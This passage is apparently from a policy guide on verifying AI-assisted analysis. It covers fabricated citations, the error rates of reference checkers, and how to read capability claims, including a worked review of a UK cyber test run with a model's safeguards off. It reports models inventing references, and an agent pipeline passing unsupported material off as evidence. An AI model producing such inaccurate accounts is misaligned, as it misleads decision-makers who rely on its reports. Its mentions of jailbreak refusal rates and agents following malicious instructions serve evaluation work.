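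The 8% also cannot be applied to written analysis, because the cadets could see the aircraft for themselves, whereas the reader of a report on a model's abilities usually has only the report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that over-reliance on automated systems seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

Defence publications have noticed the danger. An August 2025 article in CTC Sentinel, West Point's counterterrorism journal, warned against over-reliance on algorithms in operational planning and intelligence analysis. It also called AI's practical usefulness "narrow", though that claim may well be out of date. According to George, the defence website War on the Rocks rejects submissions to one of its sections if it suspects AI wrote them.

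George says there is no public case of AI-generated citations undermining a nuclear assessment. Most such assessments are secret, so outsiders would be unlikely to hear of such a case.

### Dimyanoglu's six-agent test

A public experiment offers a closer look at how AI-written intelligence analysis can go wrong. Dimyanoglu (2026), in *Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?*, describes a weekend project to automate structured analytical techniques, which are methods that intelligence analysts use to limit their own biases. They normally take a trained group a long time, and Dimyanoglu says private companies can rarely spare it. He divided the work among six kinds of AI agent:

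1. An interviewer asks the customer what they need to know and why, and turns the answers into a main question and several smaller ones.
2. A planner chooses sources from a curated list in which each source has a trust score, and avoids relying too much on any one of them.
3. A collector retrieves relevant passages word for word, without interpreting or summarising them. It never sees the main question, so that it can't look for a particular answer. If the listed sources have nothing, it may search the open web but has to mark those results as unverified.
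4. A coordinator decides which analytical techniques to use.
5. Analysts propose scenarios, try to refute them, weigh the evidence and check assumptions. They can ask for more material.
6. A reporter writes up the result. The main judgement comes first and should take under 30 seconds to read. The report also explains its position and includes alternative scenarios.

This design is more careful than having a busy official type a question into a chatbot. Dimyanoglu, who answers the question in his title with "Apparently Not", tried it on Chinese cyber operations against Taiwan. The finished report contained material that was not in the evidence the system had collected.

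The rule about quoting word for word could not prevent this. An instruction is more text on which a language model bases its predictions, so it makes exact copying more likely, but nothing in the model compares the output with the source. In Niimi's test, GPT-4.1 also invented references despite an instruction to leave uncertain fields empty. An ordinary program could enforce the rule by rejecting any quotation that doesn't match the stored page.

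The rule also applied only to the collector. The analysts were supposed to add things that were not in the sources, such as scenarios and objections. Models are trained on a great deal of text about Chinese hackers and Taiwan, so they can add plenty of plausible details. By the time the material reached the reporter, quoted evidence, inference and details from training could all look alike. A customer who reads only the 30-second judgement at the top would have little chance of telling them apart.

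Dimyanoglu's test covered one subject and did not compare the system with human analysts, so it can't support a general answer to his question. But Hirsch and colleagues also found that research tools made most of their errors while assembling the final report.

### The case for AI help

Refusing to use AI also has drawbacks. The Institute for Government describes Redbox, a British government tool that can summarise policy documents and has more than 1,000 users across two departments. Another tool, Consult, groups responses to public consultations, and the government says it does this a thousand times faster than human analysts. That speed doesn't show that Consult is accurate, but without such a tool a small team facing tens of thousands of responses may read only a sample. George adds that AI can help officials with documents in languages they don't speak.

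Of the two British evidence reviews, the AI-assisted one took 90.5 hours, 23% less than the human team's. It also used 18 references that were not among the human team's 20. Two of the three conclusions in each review were similar, which suggests that the AI tools had not badly misled their users. But two human teams might also have chosen very different references, so the test can't show how much of the gain was due to AI.

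The government departments that commissioned the reviews thought the human first draft was stronger, and the AI-assisted draft needed 27.5 hours of revision, compared with 18.25 for the human one. The 23% time saving already includes that extra work and amounts to about 27 hours, enough to spend more than an hour reading each of the AI-assisted review's 22 references. An office that used the time this way could have both a quicker draft and a more reliable one. The tools were Claude 2, GPT-4 and others from the same period, so today's tools may save more time.

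People also make mistakes that a machine could prevent. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

AI can also look for errors in finished documents. George mentions the Black Spatula Project, which uses AI to flag calculation and factual mistakes in published research, but gives no figures for how often the AI is right. Even a fairly poor checker could be useful. Suppose a report has 500 sentences, ten of them wrong, and a tool flags 80% of the wrong sentences and 5% of the correct ones. It will flag eight errors and about 25 correct sentences, so about three-quarters of its warnings will be false. A reviewer who checks those 33 sentences will still find most of the errors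 without having to check the other 467.

That reviewer needs to know enough to tell real errors from false alarms. The Government Analysis Function, which represents analysts in the British civil service, expects their work to shift from producing content towards checking what AI produces. It also lists "skill fade" as a risk, because analysts who hand over too much of their thinking for too long may become worse at checking.

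## Checking references and tracing claims to their source

Much of checking an analysis takes more patience than expertise. An official who knows little about AI can still open a link, find out whether the cited work exists, and read the passage cited for the claim. The quickest checks should come first because they expose the crudest faults, and a document full of those may not be worth reading closely.

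### A procedure in six steps

| Step | Rough time | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the link | 30 seconds | Invented links and links to the wrong work | References without a link |
| Look up the title in an index | 2 minutes | Fabricated references | Fabrications that have entered the index |
| Match author, title, venue and year | 2 minutes | Misattributed references | Real works cited for something they do not contain |
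| Find the passage | 10 minutes | Unsupported claims and invented quotations | Claims that were true when the source appeared |
| Compare scope and date | 10 minutes | Stale claims, and results stretched to other models | Mistakes the source copied from elsewhere |
| Go back to the first source | An hour or more | Claim drift | Faults in the original measurement |

The times are guesses and assume the person checking is used to searching the web. It makes sense to take every reference through the first three steps and save the other three for claims that a decision depends on.

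A working link is weak evidence that a reference is correct. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested a program that only checked whether each reference's DOI worked. The program caught 22% of the false references and wrongly flagged 4% of the genuine ones. Many references have no DOI, and a false reference can carry a real one. Rao and colleagues describe how Ansari sorted 100 fabricated references from NeurIPS papers. Sixty-six were wholly invented, 27 were partly wrong, and four used an identifier that belonged to another work. Rao and colleagues argue that checking links would catch every kind, but those four links may open normally, so the reader also has to compare the linked page with the reference.

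*GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, reports a hallucinated reference that combines the title of a real paper on web-browsing agents with the authors "John Doe and Jane Smith" and an arXiv number that leads to a different article.

For the second step, Crossref (a registry where publishers record their DOIs) and OpenAlex (an open catalogue of research) are both free to search. A work may still exist if neither has its title. When Zhao and colleagues removed non-academic works and repaired garbled titles, the share of references they could not match fell from 4.9% to 1.54%, so the search caused most of the early failures. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports that, of 75 references that software had classed as hallucinated, a second check found eight to be real.

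This problem is especially common in analyses of frontier models because they often cite system cards and evaluators' web pages, which research indexes may not list. Readers can look for these sources on the developer's or evaluator's own website.

The third step requires deciding how wrong a reference has to be before it counts as false. Sakai and colleagues called a reference hallucinated if they could find no such work, or if they found a similar one but at least two key details, such as the title and authors, matched no reliable source. Shmatko and colleagues attributed misspellings and dead links to ordinary human error. Kim and colleagues point out that conferences have not agreed on a definition, and that changing it changes which checking software scores best. An official doesn't need to settle this. A wrong page number needs correcting, but if neither the title nor the authors can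 be found, the official can ask whoever wrote the document about the reference.

The fourth step takes longer because someone has to read the source. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* lists five kinds of error in court briefs. A database lookup can find nonexistent cases and names that don't match the citation, but finding wrong page references, misquotations and misrepresented rulings requires reading the opinion.

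A source that fits the argument suspiciously well is a good one to read first. In a 2025 Mississippi case in Charlotin's database, the judge first noticed the invented cases because they were much more on point than the plaintiff's other citations.

At the fifth step, the reader compares the passage with the claim. The invented footnote, for example, cites a paper in which Hale and Osei tested one small, cheap model in 2025. The reader would write down the model, the tools it had, the success rate required and the date of the test, then check which of these the briefing had left out. The reader would then look for anything newer from the same researchers or from an evaluator.

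The last step is to follow the source's own footnotes to whoever made the measurement. For the phishing figure, this would have led from KnowBe4's blog to ENISA and back to KnowBe4. If the footnotes end at a document with no data, the claim has no visible evidence behind it, however many people repeat it.

### Lateral reading

Lateral reading means leaving a page to see what others say about the people behind it. This is a better way to find out whether they are trustworthy than reading the page closely. Wineburg and McGrew (2019), in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, watched ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge unfamiliar websites. One task compared articles by the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for US children's doctors, and the American College of Pediatricians, a much smaller group that had split from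 it over social issues. All the fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, as did half the historians and a fifth of the students. The fact-checkers had quickly opened new tabs to look up both organizations, while many of the others stayed on the pages and judged them by their appearance and references.

The study was small, and fact-checkers differ from historians in more ways than this one habit. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence that people can learn the method. Among 499 high-school students, those whose classes had six 50-minute lessons improved significantly more at judging online sources than those in matched classes without the lessons. These were teenagers rather than officials, but many officials will be in the same position when they open a report from an organization they have never heard of.

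A search of this kind would have shown that Safe Security, whose staff helped write the paper on AI and ransomware, sells software to defend against such attacks. It might not have exposed the problem with the 80% figure, because until security researchers criticized the paper in October 2025, much of what a search turned up would have been evidence of MIT's good reputation and articles repeating the number. Lateral reading checks a source's reputation and interests, so it supplements the six steps but can't replace them.

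### How automated checkers work

Software can do much of the first three steps. A typical checker extracts the reference list from a PDF, splits each entry into fields such as author, title and year, searches one or more indexes, and scores how well the best match fits. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) describes a free web tool that works roughly this way, searching Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar.

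The scoring can be quite simple. Sakai and colleagues compared titles with the formula

similarity = 1 − *d* / *L*,

where *d* is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one title into the other and *L* is the length of the longer title. They accepted anything from 0.9 upward as a match. METR's "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" has 43 characters. If a chatbot changed "Long" to "Hard", *d* would be 4 and the similarity 1 − 4/43 ≈ 0.91, so the altered title would pass. A stricter threshold would catch it, but would also reject more genuine titles that the software had misread from the PDF.

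GPTZero's Hallucination Check uses an AI agent to look for each reference online and flags any it can't find. Shmatko and colleagues, who work for the company, say it catches 99 of every 100 flawed citations. They admit it also flags genuine sources, such as archival documents with no online record, and advise having a person check every flag.

Damien Charlotin built his reference checker, PelAIkan, from his database of court cases. TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) reports that the free version covers three documents a month. According to Techdirt's *South Africa Used AI To Write Its Now Withdrawn AI Policy*, Charlotin's software led him to at least four apparently nonexistent references in that policy. News24 counted at least six, but both counts are minimums, so the software's miss rate can't be calculated from them. Charlotin's page includes no accuracy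 figures.

### What independent tests found

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five free checkers on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found problems with 33. The best checker, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 bad references came from one document.

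Researchers who built competing tools ran two outside tests of GPTZero, so they had some interest in it doing badly. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, found that GPTZero caught 338 of 467 false references from real manuscripts and wrongly flagged 1,358 of 2,889 genuine ones. In Li, Lin and Ma (2026), *Source or It Didn't Happen*, it caught 757 of 1,122 false references and wrongly flagged 372 of 1,001 genuine ones. Li and colleagues made most of their false references by altering one detail of a real one, and some of those changes are subtler than what GPTZero is designed to find, but both results are still far below 99 in 100.

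To interpret these rates, a reader needs to know how many references are false to begin with. Suppose a report has 500 references, 25 of them false. A checker that catches 95% of the false references and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones will give 0.95 × 25 ≈ 24 correct warnings and 0.05 × 475 ≈ 24 incorrect ones. Half its warnings are wrong, even though it classifies 95% of the references correctly.

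That imaginary checker is about as good as the one Shi and colleagues built and tested themselves. Applied to the same report, the measured rates of other tools would give much longer lists:

| Checker | Tested by | False references caught | Genuine ones flagged | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | Shi and colleagues | 95% | 5% | 24 | 24 |
| GPTZero | Shi and colleagues | 72% | 47% | 18 | 223 |
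| GPTZero | Li and colleagues | 67% | 37% | 17 | 177 |
| RefChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 97% | 51% | 24 | 241 |
| CheckIfExist | Badalova and Mayr | 94% | 48% | 23 | 227 |
| Hallucinator | Badalova and Mayr | 88% | 39% | 22 | 187 |
| HalluCiteChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 55% | 28% | 14 | 134 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no search | Kim and colleagues | 92% | 16% | 23 | 76 |

Rows from different tests can't be ranked against each other. Hallucinator detected 88% of Badalova and Mayr's bad references but only 27% of those that Li and colleagues tested in PDFs, probably because it relies on titles and authors, while many of the fakes in the PDFs had a wrong year or venue. Clean test data can also make a tool look more accurate than it would be in practice. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references in a set they had assembled from clean records, but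 1,379 of 2,889 from real manuscripts. Government reports cite statutes, web pages and agency papers as well as research, so these tools may well do worse on them.

The reliability of a reference checker's warnings depends as much on the share of false references as on the tool. In Deloitte's Australian welfare review, GPTZero counted 19 hallucinations among 141 citations. A checker that catches 95% of false references and wrongly flags 5% of real ones would correctly flag about 18 of those citations and wrongly flag about six. In a report with one false reference out of 500, it would wrongly flag about 25 and probably catch the false one. Most scientific papers are much closer to the second case. Badalova and Mayr cite an audit in *The Lancet* that found a fabricated reference in only one of every 277 biomedical papers in early 2026, though that was up from one in 2,828 in 2023.

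### Why a person has to review the flags

Many false alarms have simple causes, such as a title split across two pages or a paper missing from one index. More searching does not necessarily prevent them. Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 look up each reference in several databases. It caught 97% of the false references, up from 84% without the lookups, but wrongly flagged 48% of the genuine ones. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match.

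Running a conventional program first and passing only the uncertain cases to a language model gave much better results. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, this method caught 99% of the false references and wrongly flagged about 4% of the genuine ones. Those figures are a best case, since the program was developed alongside the test.

Some models are also less reliable at checking new papers, and most work on frontier models is new. Without search, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of genuine papers from 2021 to 2023 and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025. Like some other models, it seems to treat unfamiliar papers as fake. The two Claude models that Kim and colleagues tested, which had more recent training data, did not do noticeably worse on the newer papers.

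The number of flags in a document is a useful clue to whether it contains a hallucinated reference. Only a tenth of the papers that Sakai and colleagues' software flagged contained one. The rate was 5% for papers with a single flag and 61% for those with exactly four, and all ten papers with nine or more flags had one. More flags give more chances of a hit, but if each flag had an independent 5.45% chance of being right, only about 20% of papers with four flags would contain a hallucinated reference (1 − 0.9455⁴). False references evidently cluster in the same papers. Yet papers with one or two flags made up about two-thirds of the confirmed cases, so checking only papers with more flags would miss most of them.

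How much the false alarms matter depends on what an office does with the flagged references. If each check takes five minutes, an office reviewing its own draft could check CiteAudit's 48 flags in four hours and RefChecker's 265 in about 22. Looking up all 500 references by hand would take nearly 42 hours, so even RefChecker saves about half the work. Similarly, Lechowicz reports in *Checking Citations Against Authoritative Sources in the AI Era* that a checker he wrote often clears most of a bibliography, leaving him to look into the rest.

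A conference that rejected papers because an automated checker flagged their references would falsely accuse people, often in large numbers. Kim and colleagues report that ICLR, a leading AI conference, screened its 2026 submissions with such a checker and acknowledged a significant rate of false positives. ICLR rejected papers only for confirmed hallucinations. Confirming that a reference is wrong does not show how the error arose. After GPTZero published its list, one research team replied that it had made a mistake in generating the reference and named the real paper it had meant to cite.

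A reference that passes every automated check may still fail to support the claim it is cited for. This is the most common fault in reports from research tools, and none of the checkers in the table tests for it.

### Why detectors of AI-written text don't help here

Software such as Pangram estimates whether a language model wrote a passage. Badalova and Mayr call these detectors unsuitable for checking references, because they don't test whether a cited work exists. A report's references may be accurate or false, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

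GPTZero scanned the NeurIPS papers with faulty references for AI-generated text. Its chief executive, Edward Tian, told Fortune (2026) that only about half were likely to be AI-generated or showed heavy AI use. If he is right, an editor who checked references only in papers that a text detector had flagged would have missed about half of those with faulty references.

Tian, whose company sells both products, also argued that detecting hallucinations is a different class of problem from detecting AI-written text. The difference matters to an accused author because anyone can settle a dispute over a reference by producing the cited work. A writer whose text is wrongly flagged as AI-generated has no comparable way to prove they wrote it themselves.

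### Rules that make someone responsible

US intelligence agencies had rules on sourcing well before chatbots. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, express their uncertainty, and separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. Directive 206 requires them to document the sources in finished analysis so that readers can judge them. Both directives came from reforms made after the agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons programs. The agencies have since added guidance on citing AI output.

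A footnote that names a chatbot is honest but gives the reader no evidence to examine. To satisfy the purpose of Directive 206, an analyst would have to trace the chatbot's answer to documents and cite those. Dimyanoglu's six-agent system didn't meet Directive 203's separation requirement because it mixed collected evidence with material from the model. Outsiders can't tell how well real analysts comply, because most of their work is secret.

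Contracts can impose duties on consultants. After Deloitte included false references in the health workforce plan, Newfoundland and Labrador began requiring bidders, in its request for proposals, to disclose "all intended uses of AI and/or machine learning". The province also reserved the right to assess AI-related risks before or after awarding a contract. iAfrica quotes the clause but credits it to the "Canadian government", a small case of claim drift. The quoted clause covers only planned uses, so it could easily miss a consultant who later decides to use a chatbot. It also does not require anyone to check references.

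Parliaments mostly rely on older rules about honesty. In Westminster-style systems, knowingly giving false evidence to a committee can be contempt of parliament. That rule does little to deter a witness who pastes in a chatbot's answer and believes it, as the academics who accused KPMG and Deloitte of scandals a chatbot had invented apparently did.

Courts take a simpler approach and hold whoever signs a filing responsible for it. In *Versant Funding v. Teras*, a US case in Charlotin's database, one lawyer used an AI tool that invented a case, and a second signed the filing without checking it. The judge fined the first $1,000 and the second $500, and made them liable for the other side's costs.

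Publishers use both disclosure rules and penalties. According to George, *Nature* requires authors to disclose certain uses of generative AI. NeurIPS can reject a paper or revoke its acceptance for hallucinated citations. Lechowicz reports that arXiv now penalizes a paper's listed authors for incorrect references. Badalova and Mayr cite a *Nature* article with a headline about researchers facing a ban.

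The evidence on compliance is discouraging, though none of it compares behaviour before and after a rule. NeurIPS had already accepted the 53 affected papers that GPTZero found. Badalova and Mayr report that ACL's final checks in 2026 found citations to nonexistent works in more than 100 accepted papers. Li and colleagues collected 647 submissions that ICLR had rejected for fabricated references. Despite three years of fines, Charlotin's database grew from 1,455 cases in May 2026 to 1,545 by 4 June, though more diligent reporting may explain some of the growth.

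ICLR's rejections show that it enforces its rule, but nobody can count how many authors such rules have persuaded to check their references. arXiv's older moderation also kept out some bad papers. Zhao and colleagues found that 2.2% of the references in manuscripts rejected in August 2025 were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. The new penalties are too recent to judge.

### Disclosure or verification?

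George complains that current systems depend heavily on voluntary disclosure and goodwill. Voluntary disclosure failed in South Africa, where the two suspended officials had not told anyone they used ChatGPT. People who skip checking references seem unlikely to be careful about disclosure. Honest writers also have a reason not to disclose AI use, since Burlacu's survey found that policymakers strongly dislike summaries written by AI alone.

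A truthful disclosure of AI use may prompt a reader to look harder, but it doesn't identify which of 67 references are false. Checking every reference can catch the false ones whether they came from a chatbot, a polluted database or a tired person, and it doesn't depend on anyone admitting the fault. George proposes that governments commission reference audits before publishing research, much as they require financial audits before publishing budgets. At five minutes a reference, a basic audit of a 500-reference report takes one person about a week, a small expense compared with the $1.2 million that iAfrica gives as the price of Deloitte's health plan.

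When a model's answers are the evidence, disclosure lets readers question the method in a way that checking references can't. The Tony Blair Institute's estimate rested on GPT-4's answers about 19,281 tasks, however accurate its references were. Readers could question that method only because the institute had described it. A statement that "AI tools assisted in preparing this report" could cover anything from a spelling check to the central finding, so a disclosure is most useful when it describes what the model did, including the prompts and the model's version.

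If an office can enforce only one rule, requiring verification is the better choice, and the author can do most of the work. The office could ask for a short table that gives the supporting passage, the model tested and the test date for each claim that matters to the decision. Writers who have read the sources can fill this in quickly, while the rest will have to open them and may find a false reference before anyone else does.

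## Checking what a model can actually do

Even a correctly cited test result may hold only under the conditions of the test, so checking a capability claim means finding out what the testers did.

### Questions that make a claim testable

"AI can now hack company networks" is too vague to be right or wrong. It becomes testable once somebody answers these questions:

- Which model was it, and which version?
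- When did the test take place?
- What tools and computing effort did the model have, and were its safeguards on?
- What was the task, and how many attempts succeeded?
- What is the result compared with?
- Who ran the test, and what did they stand to gain?

A name often covers several models. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, counts 32 models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The smallest can run on a phone and the largest has 235 billion parameters, so a reader learns very little from the claim "Qwen3 can do this." A closed model can also change while keeping its name. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a simulated attack called Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before. The newer version solved it in 3 of 10 attempts.

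The version of a model on sale may differ from the one in the announcement. Ferren reports in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that Anthropic apologized in June 2026 for silently limiting Fable 5's answers to users it suspected of trying to copy the model. Fable 5 also redirected questions about cybersecurity to less capable models. A researcher testing Fable 5 through the ordinary product could have unknowingly measured a restricted version or another model.

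AISI has usually asked developers to switch off their cyber safeguards for its tests, to "best assess the maximum capability of models". The results indicate what an attacker could do with a model after getting around the safeguards, but not what an ordinary customer can do with it.

The number of attempts matters because these tests are expensive and the samples are small. AISI's simulation The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a company network. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a later AISI post gives 3 of 10. The difference is one success, though a careless writer could call it a 50% improvement. In the later post, the newer Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10, twice as many as GPT-5.5. If the two models were equally good and had nine successes between them, a split at least that uneven would happen about 37% of the time.

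Comparisons need checking too. GPT-5.5 solved one of AISI's problems in 10 minutes 22 seconds, and AISI said a human expert could spend about 12 hours on it. That makes the model about seventy times faster, but the ratio relies on one problem and an approximate figure for the human. According to Remler's summary, agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. Without the underlying rates, a reader can't tell whether that means 12% against 1% or 96% against 8%.

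### Ranking the evidence

The best evidence comes from testers who have good access to the model, publish their methods and gain nothing from the result. Few testers meet all three conditions, so the order below is only a starting point.

| Evidence, strongest first | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by government bodies, such as AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | What a model can do at full strength on tasks chosen for their security importance | How the public version behaves, or how untested models compare |
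| Independent evaluators, such as METR and Epoch AI | Trends across many developers' models | What developers keep to themselves |
| Developers' system cards | Results for unreleased versions and for safeguards | Whether the developer left out unflattering tests |
| Research papers | Methods in enough detail to repeat | Usually, what the newest models can do |
| Press reports | That a result exists and where to look for it | The conditions, which headlines tend to drop |
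| Vendor claims | What a seller wants buyers to believe | Whether it is true, unless the seller publishes data |

A system card for the model in question is better evidence than a government test of a different model. A chatbot's opinion of what AI can do doesn't belong in the table, because it isn't based on any testing.

Good sources can also seem to disagree. AISI reported in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra solved its hardest simulated network in every completed run. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved none of the company's "Elite" challenges, although it improved substantially on the easier ones. Irregular's challenges involve attacking current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, while AISI's network was a simulation with older security patches. Both results can be right, but quoting only one can make the model look either nearly unstoppable or rather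 limited.

System cards and other developer documents contain figures that outsiders can't easily get. OpenAI says that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, measured on requests OpenAI chose. Attackers can try more than once, so the share of them that Astra stops may not be 91.5%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed would be 59% (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI monitors accounts, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

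The exact wording of a developer's conclusion also matters. OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) fairly paraphrased this as "could meet" the threshold. A briefing that said Astra *had met* it would need other evidence.

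Developers' announcements are vendor claims too, even when they are alarming. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to launch an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks and had been released with less fuss. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiled the public evidence from all sides of the dispute, which is usually more useful than trying to decide whether Anthropic is trustworthy.

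### What outsiders can learn about architecture

Outsiders can check the size of an open-weight model because its parameters can be downloaded. Remler's chart of model sizes, current to 31 March 2026, lists 671 billion parameters for DeepSeek-R1, 744 billion for Zhipu's GLM-5.1 and 120 billion for OpenAI's gpt-oss. These numbers help readers work out who could run a model. Compressed to four bits (half a byte) per parameter, DeepSeek-R1 needs about 336 gigabytes of memory for the parameters alone, far more than an ordinary laptop has.

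Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, so their active parameter count is smaller than their total. One model's total count isn't comparable with another's active count, so each parameter count in a briefing should be labeled as total or active.

The downloaded file doesn't include the training data or a record of what the training cost. Examining the file also usually isn't enough to determine whether the developer trained the model on a rival's answers, as several American companies accuse Chinese companies of doing.

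For closed models, the same chart gives about one trillion parameters for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about three trillion for Grok 4.20, with asterisks that mean "estimated or undisclosed". GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 have asterisks and no number. An AI-written summary could easily copy "3 trillion" and omit the asterisk. Outsiders can measure a closed model's speed and look up its price, which narrows the guesses a little, but many designs could produce the same speed. If a developer hasn't published a figure, a briefing should list the figure as "undisclosed" or name whoever made the estimate.

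Once a developer has released a model's parameters, users can remove the safeguards and run unmonitored copies, as the AI Security Institute points out. A safety test run on an open-weight model without safeguards therefore shows what any competent user can get the model to do.

### One sentence, checked from start to finish

Here is an invented sentence of the kind that a policy brief might contain in December 2026:

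> The UK government has confirmed that GPT-6.2 Astra can hack into a secure company network in five hours for about $50.

A search turns up plenty of support. The five-hour time is in the headlines of Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The $50 figure is in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), which explains that both numbers come from the model's quickest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes.

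All three articles trace back to test results that AISI published on 1 December. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states in its abstract that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged". *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a fuller account of the technical report.

AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. Nobody deliberately added a way to break in. Each model started on a separate computer that could reach the network but had no passwords for it. It had to obtain the scrambled password of the main administrator account for the research systems, which would give the model control of those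 systems.

GPT-6.2 Astra managed this in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The parts of the invented sentence compare with the test as follows:

| Words in the brief | What AISI found |
|---|---|
| "The UK government has confirmed" | One government body reported one set of tests |
| "GPT-6.2 Astra" | The right model, but with its cyber safeguards off |
| "can hack into" | It gained control of the research systems, after a router fault gave it an easier start than AISI intended |
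| "a secure company network" | A small simulation with automated protection and no security staff |
| "in five hours for about $50" | The fastest run; the median was 15.4 hours and $168 |

The router fault probably matters most. It let the model make its connections appear to come from inside the network, so it could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The test is therefore better evidence of what the model can do once it can reach a company's internal systems than of whether it can reach them.

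AISI also had to turn off some Windows protections, including Credential Guard, which protects stored login details, because they didn't work well in the simulation. That may have made some steps easier, since the model was trying to steal a password. And the network had no cloud services, which most real organizations now depend on.

Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence that the model can usually solve this network, but it doesn't show that the model always will. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

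Dismissing the result as only a simulation would be just as wrong. AISI noted that better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human guiding it could improve the results. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no model had completed even The Last Ones, a weakly defended network, until April. The NCSC titled its response *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

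An accurate version of the sentence could read:

In tests published on 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards off and no human help, took control of the research systems in a small simulated company network in all 12 attempts. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The network had automated protection but no security staff, and a router fault gave the model an easier start than intended. The result does not show how well the public version would do against a real company.

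That is about four times as long as the original, and an aide may have room for only one sentence. The safeguards, the simulation and the lack of defenders then matter more than the time and cost: "With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra broke through a simulated company network in all 12 government tests, though no security staff were defending it."

### Who should test the models?

The main argument for government testing is that a government can combine access to the models with secret knowledge of how attackers work, and it doesn't sell AI. The NCSC's help with Zero Energy is a good example. Remler thinks the US government does far too little testing, at least of Chinese models. By June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which includes CAISI, had published three assessments of these models, each weeks or months after testing finished. He wants an assessment within 72 hours of each major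 Chinese release, and $10–20 million a year for CAISI to do it. Otherwise, he argues, companies will adopt the models with no independent assessment.

Serious tests are slow. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours. A team with 72 hours could run many copies at once, but it would have hardly any time to notice something like the router fault and start again. Remler accepts that the first assessment may be preliminary. His minimum list covers hijacking of agents, jailbreaking and censorship, which are probably quicker to test than a long cyberattack. A three-day report on these risks would be useful if it carried a date and a fuller report replaced it.

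Remler also complains that AISI "has never once mentioned a Chinese model" in its publications. Since April, AISI has written about the gap in cyber ability between open-weight and closed models, and many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so it is worth checking whether the complaint still holds before repeating it.

Governments have interests too. A defence department seeking money for AI has some reason to exaggerate what China's models can do. Executive Order 14409, which set up classified tests of frontier models' cyber abilities in the United States, also has a structural problem, because the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would give the testing to federally funded research centres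 such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already do classified work and take no money from the AI developers they would assess. The proposal's estimated cost is $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that.

This would separate the testers from the people who make the decision, and the centres could answer "undetermined", which is better than forcing a yes or no. But the Department of Defense would pay the centres, so they would be independent of the AI companies but not of the government. The NSA would still make the final decision. The centres' reports would also be classified, so most legislators' aides would have no more evidence to read than they do now.

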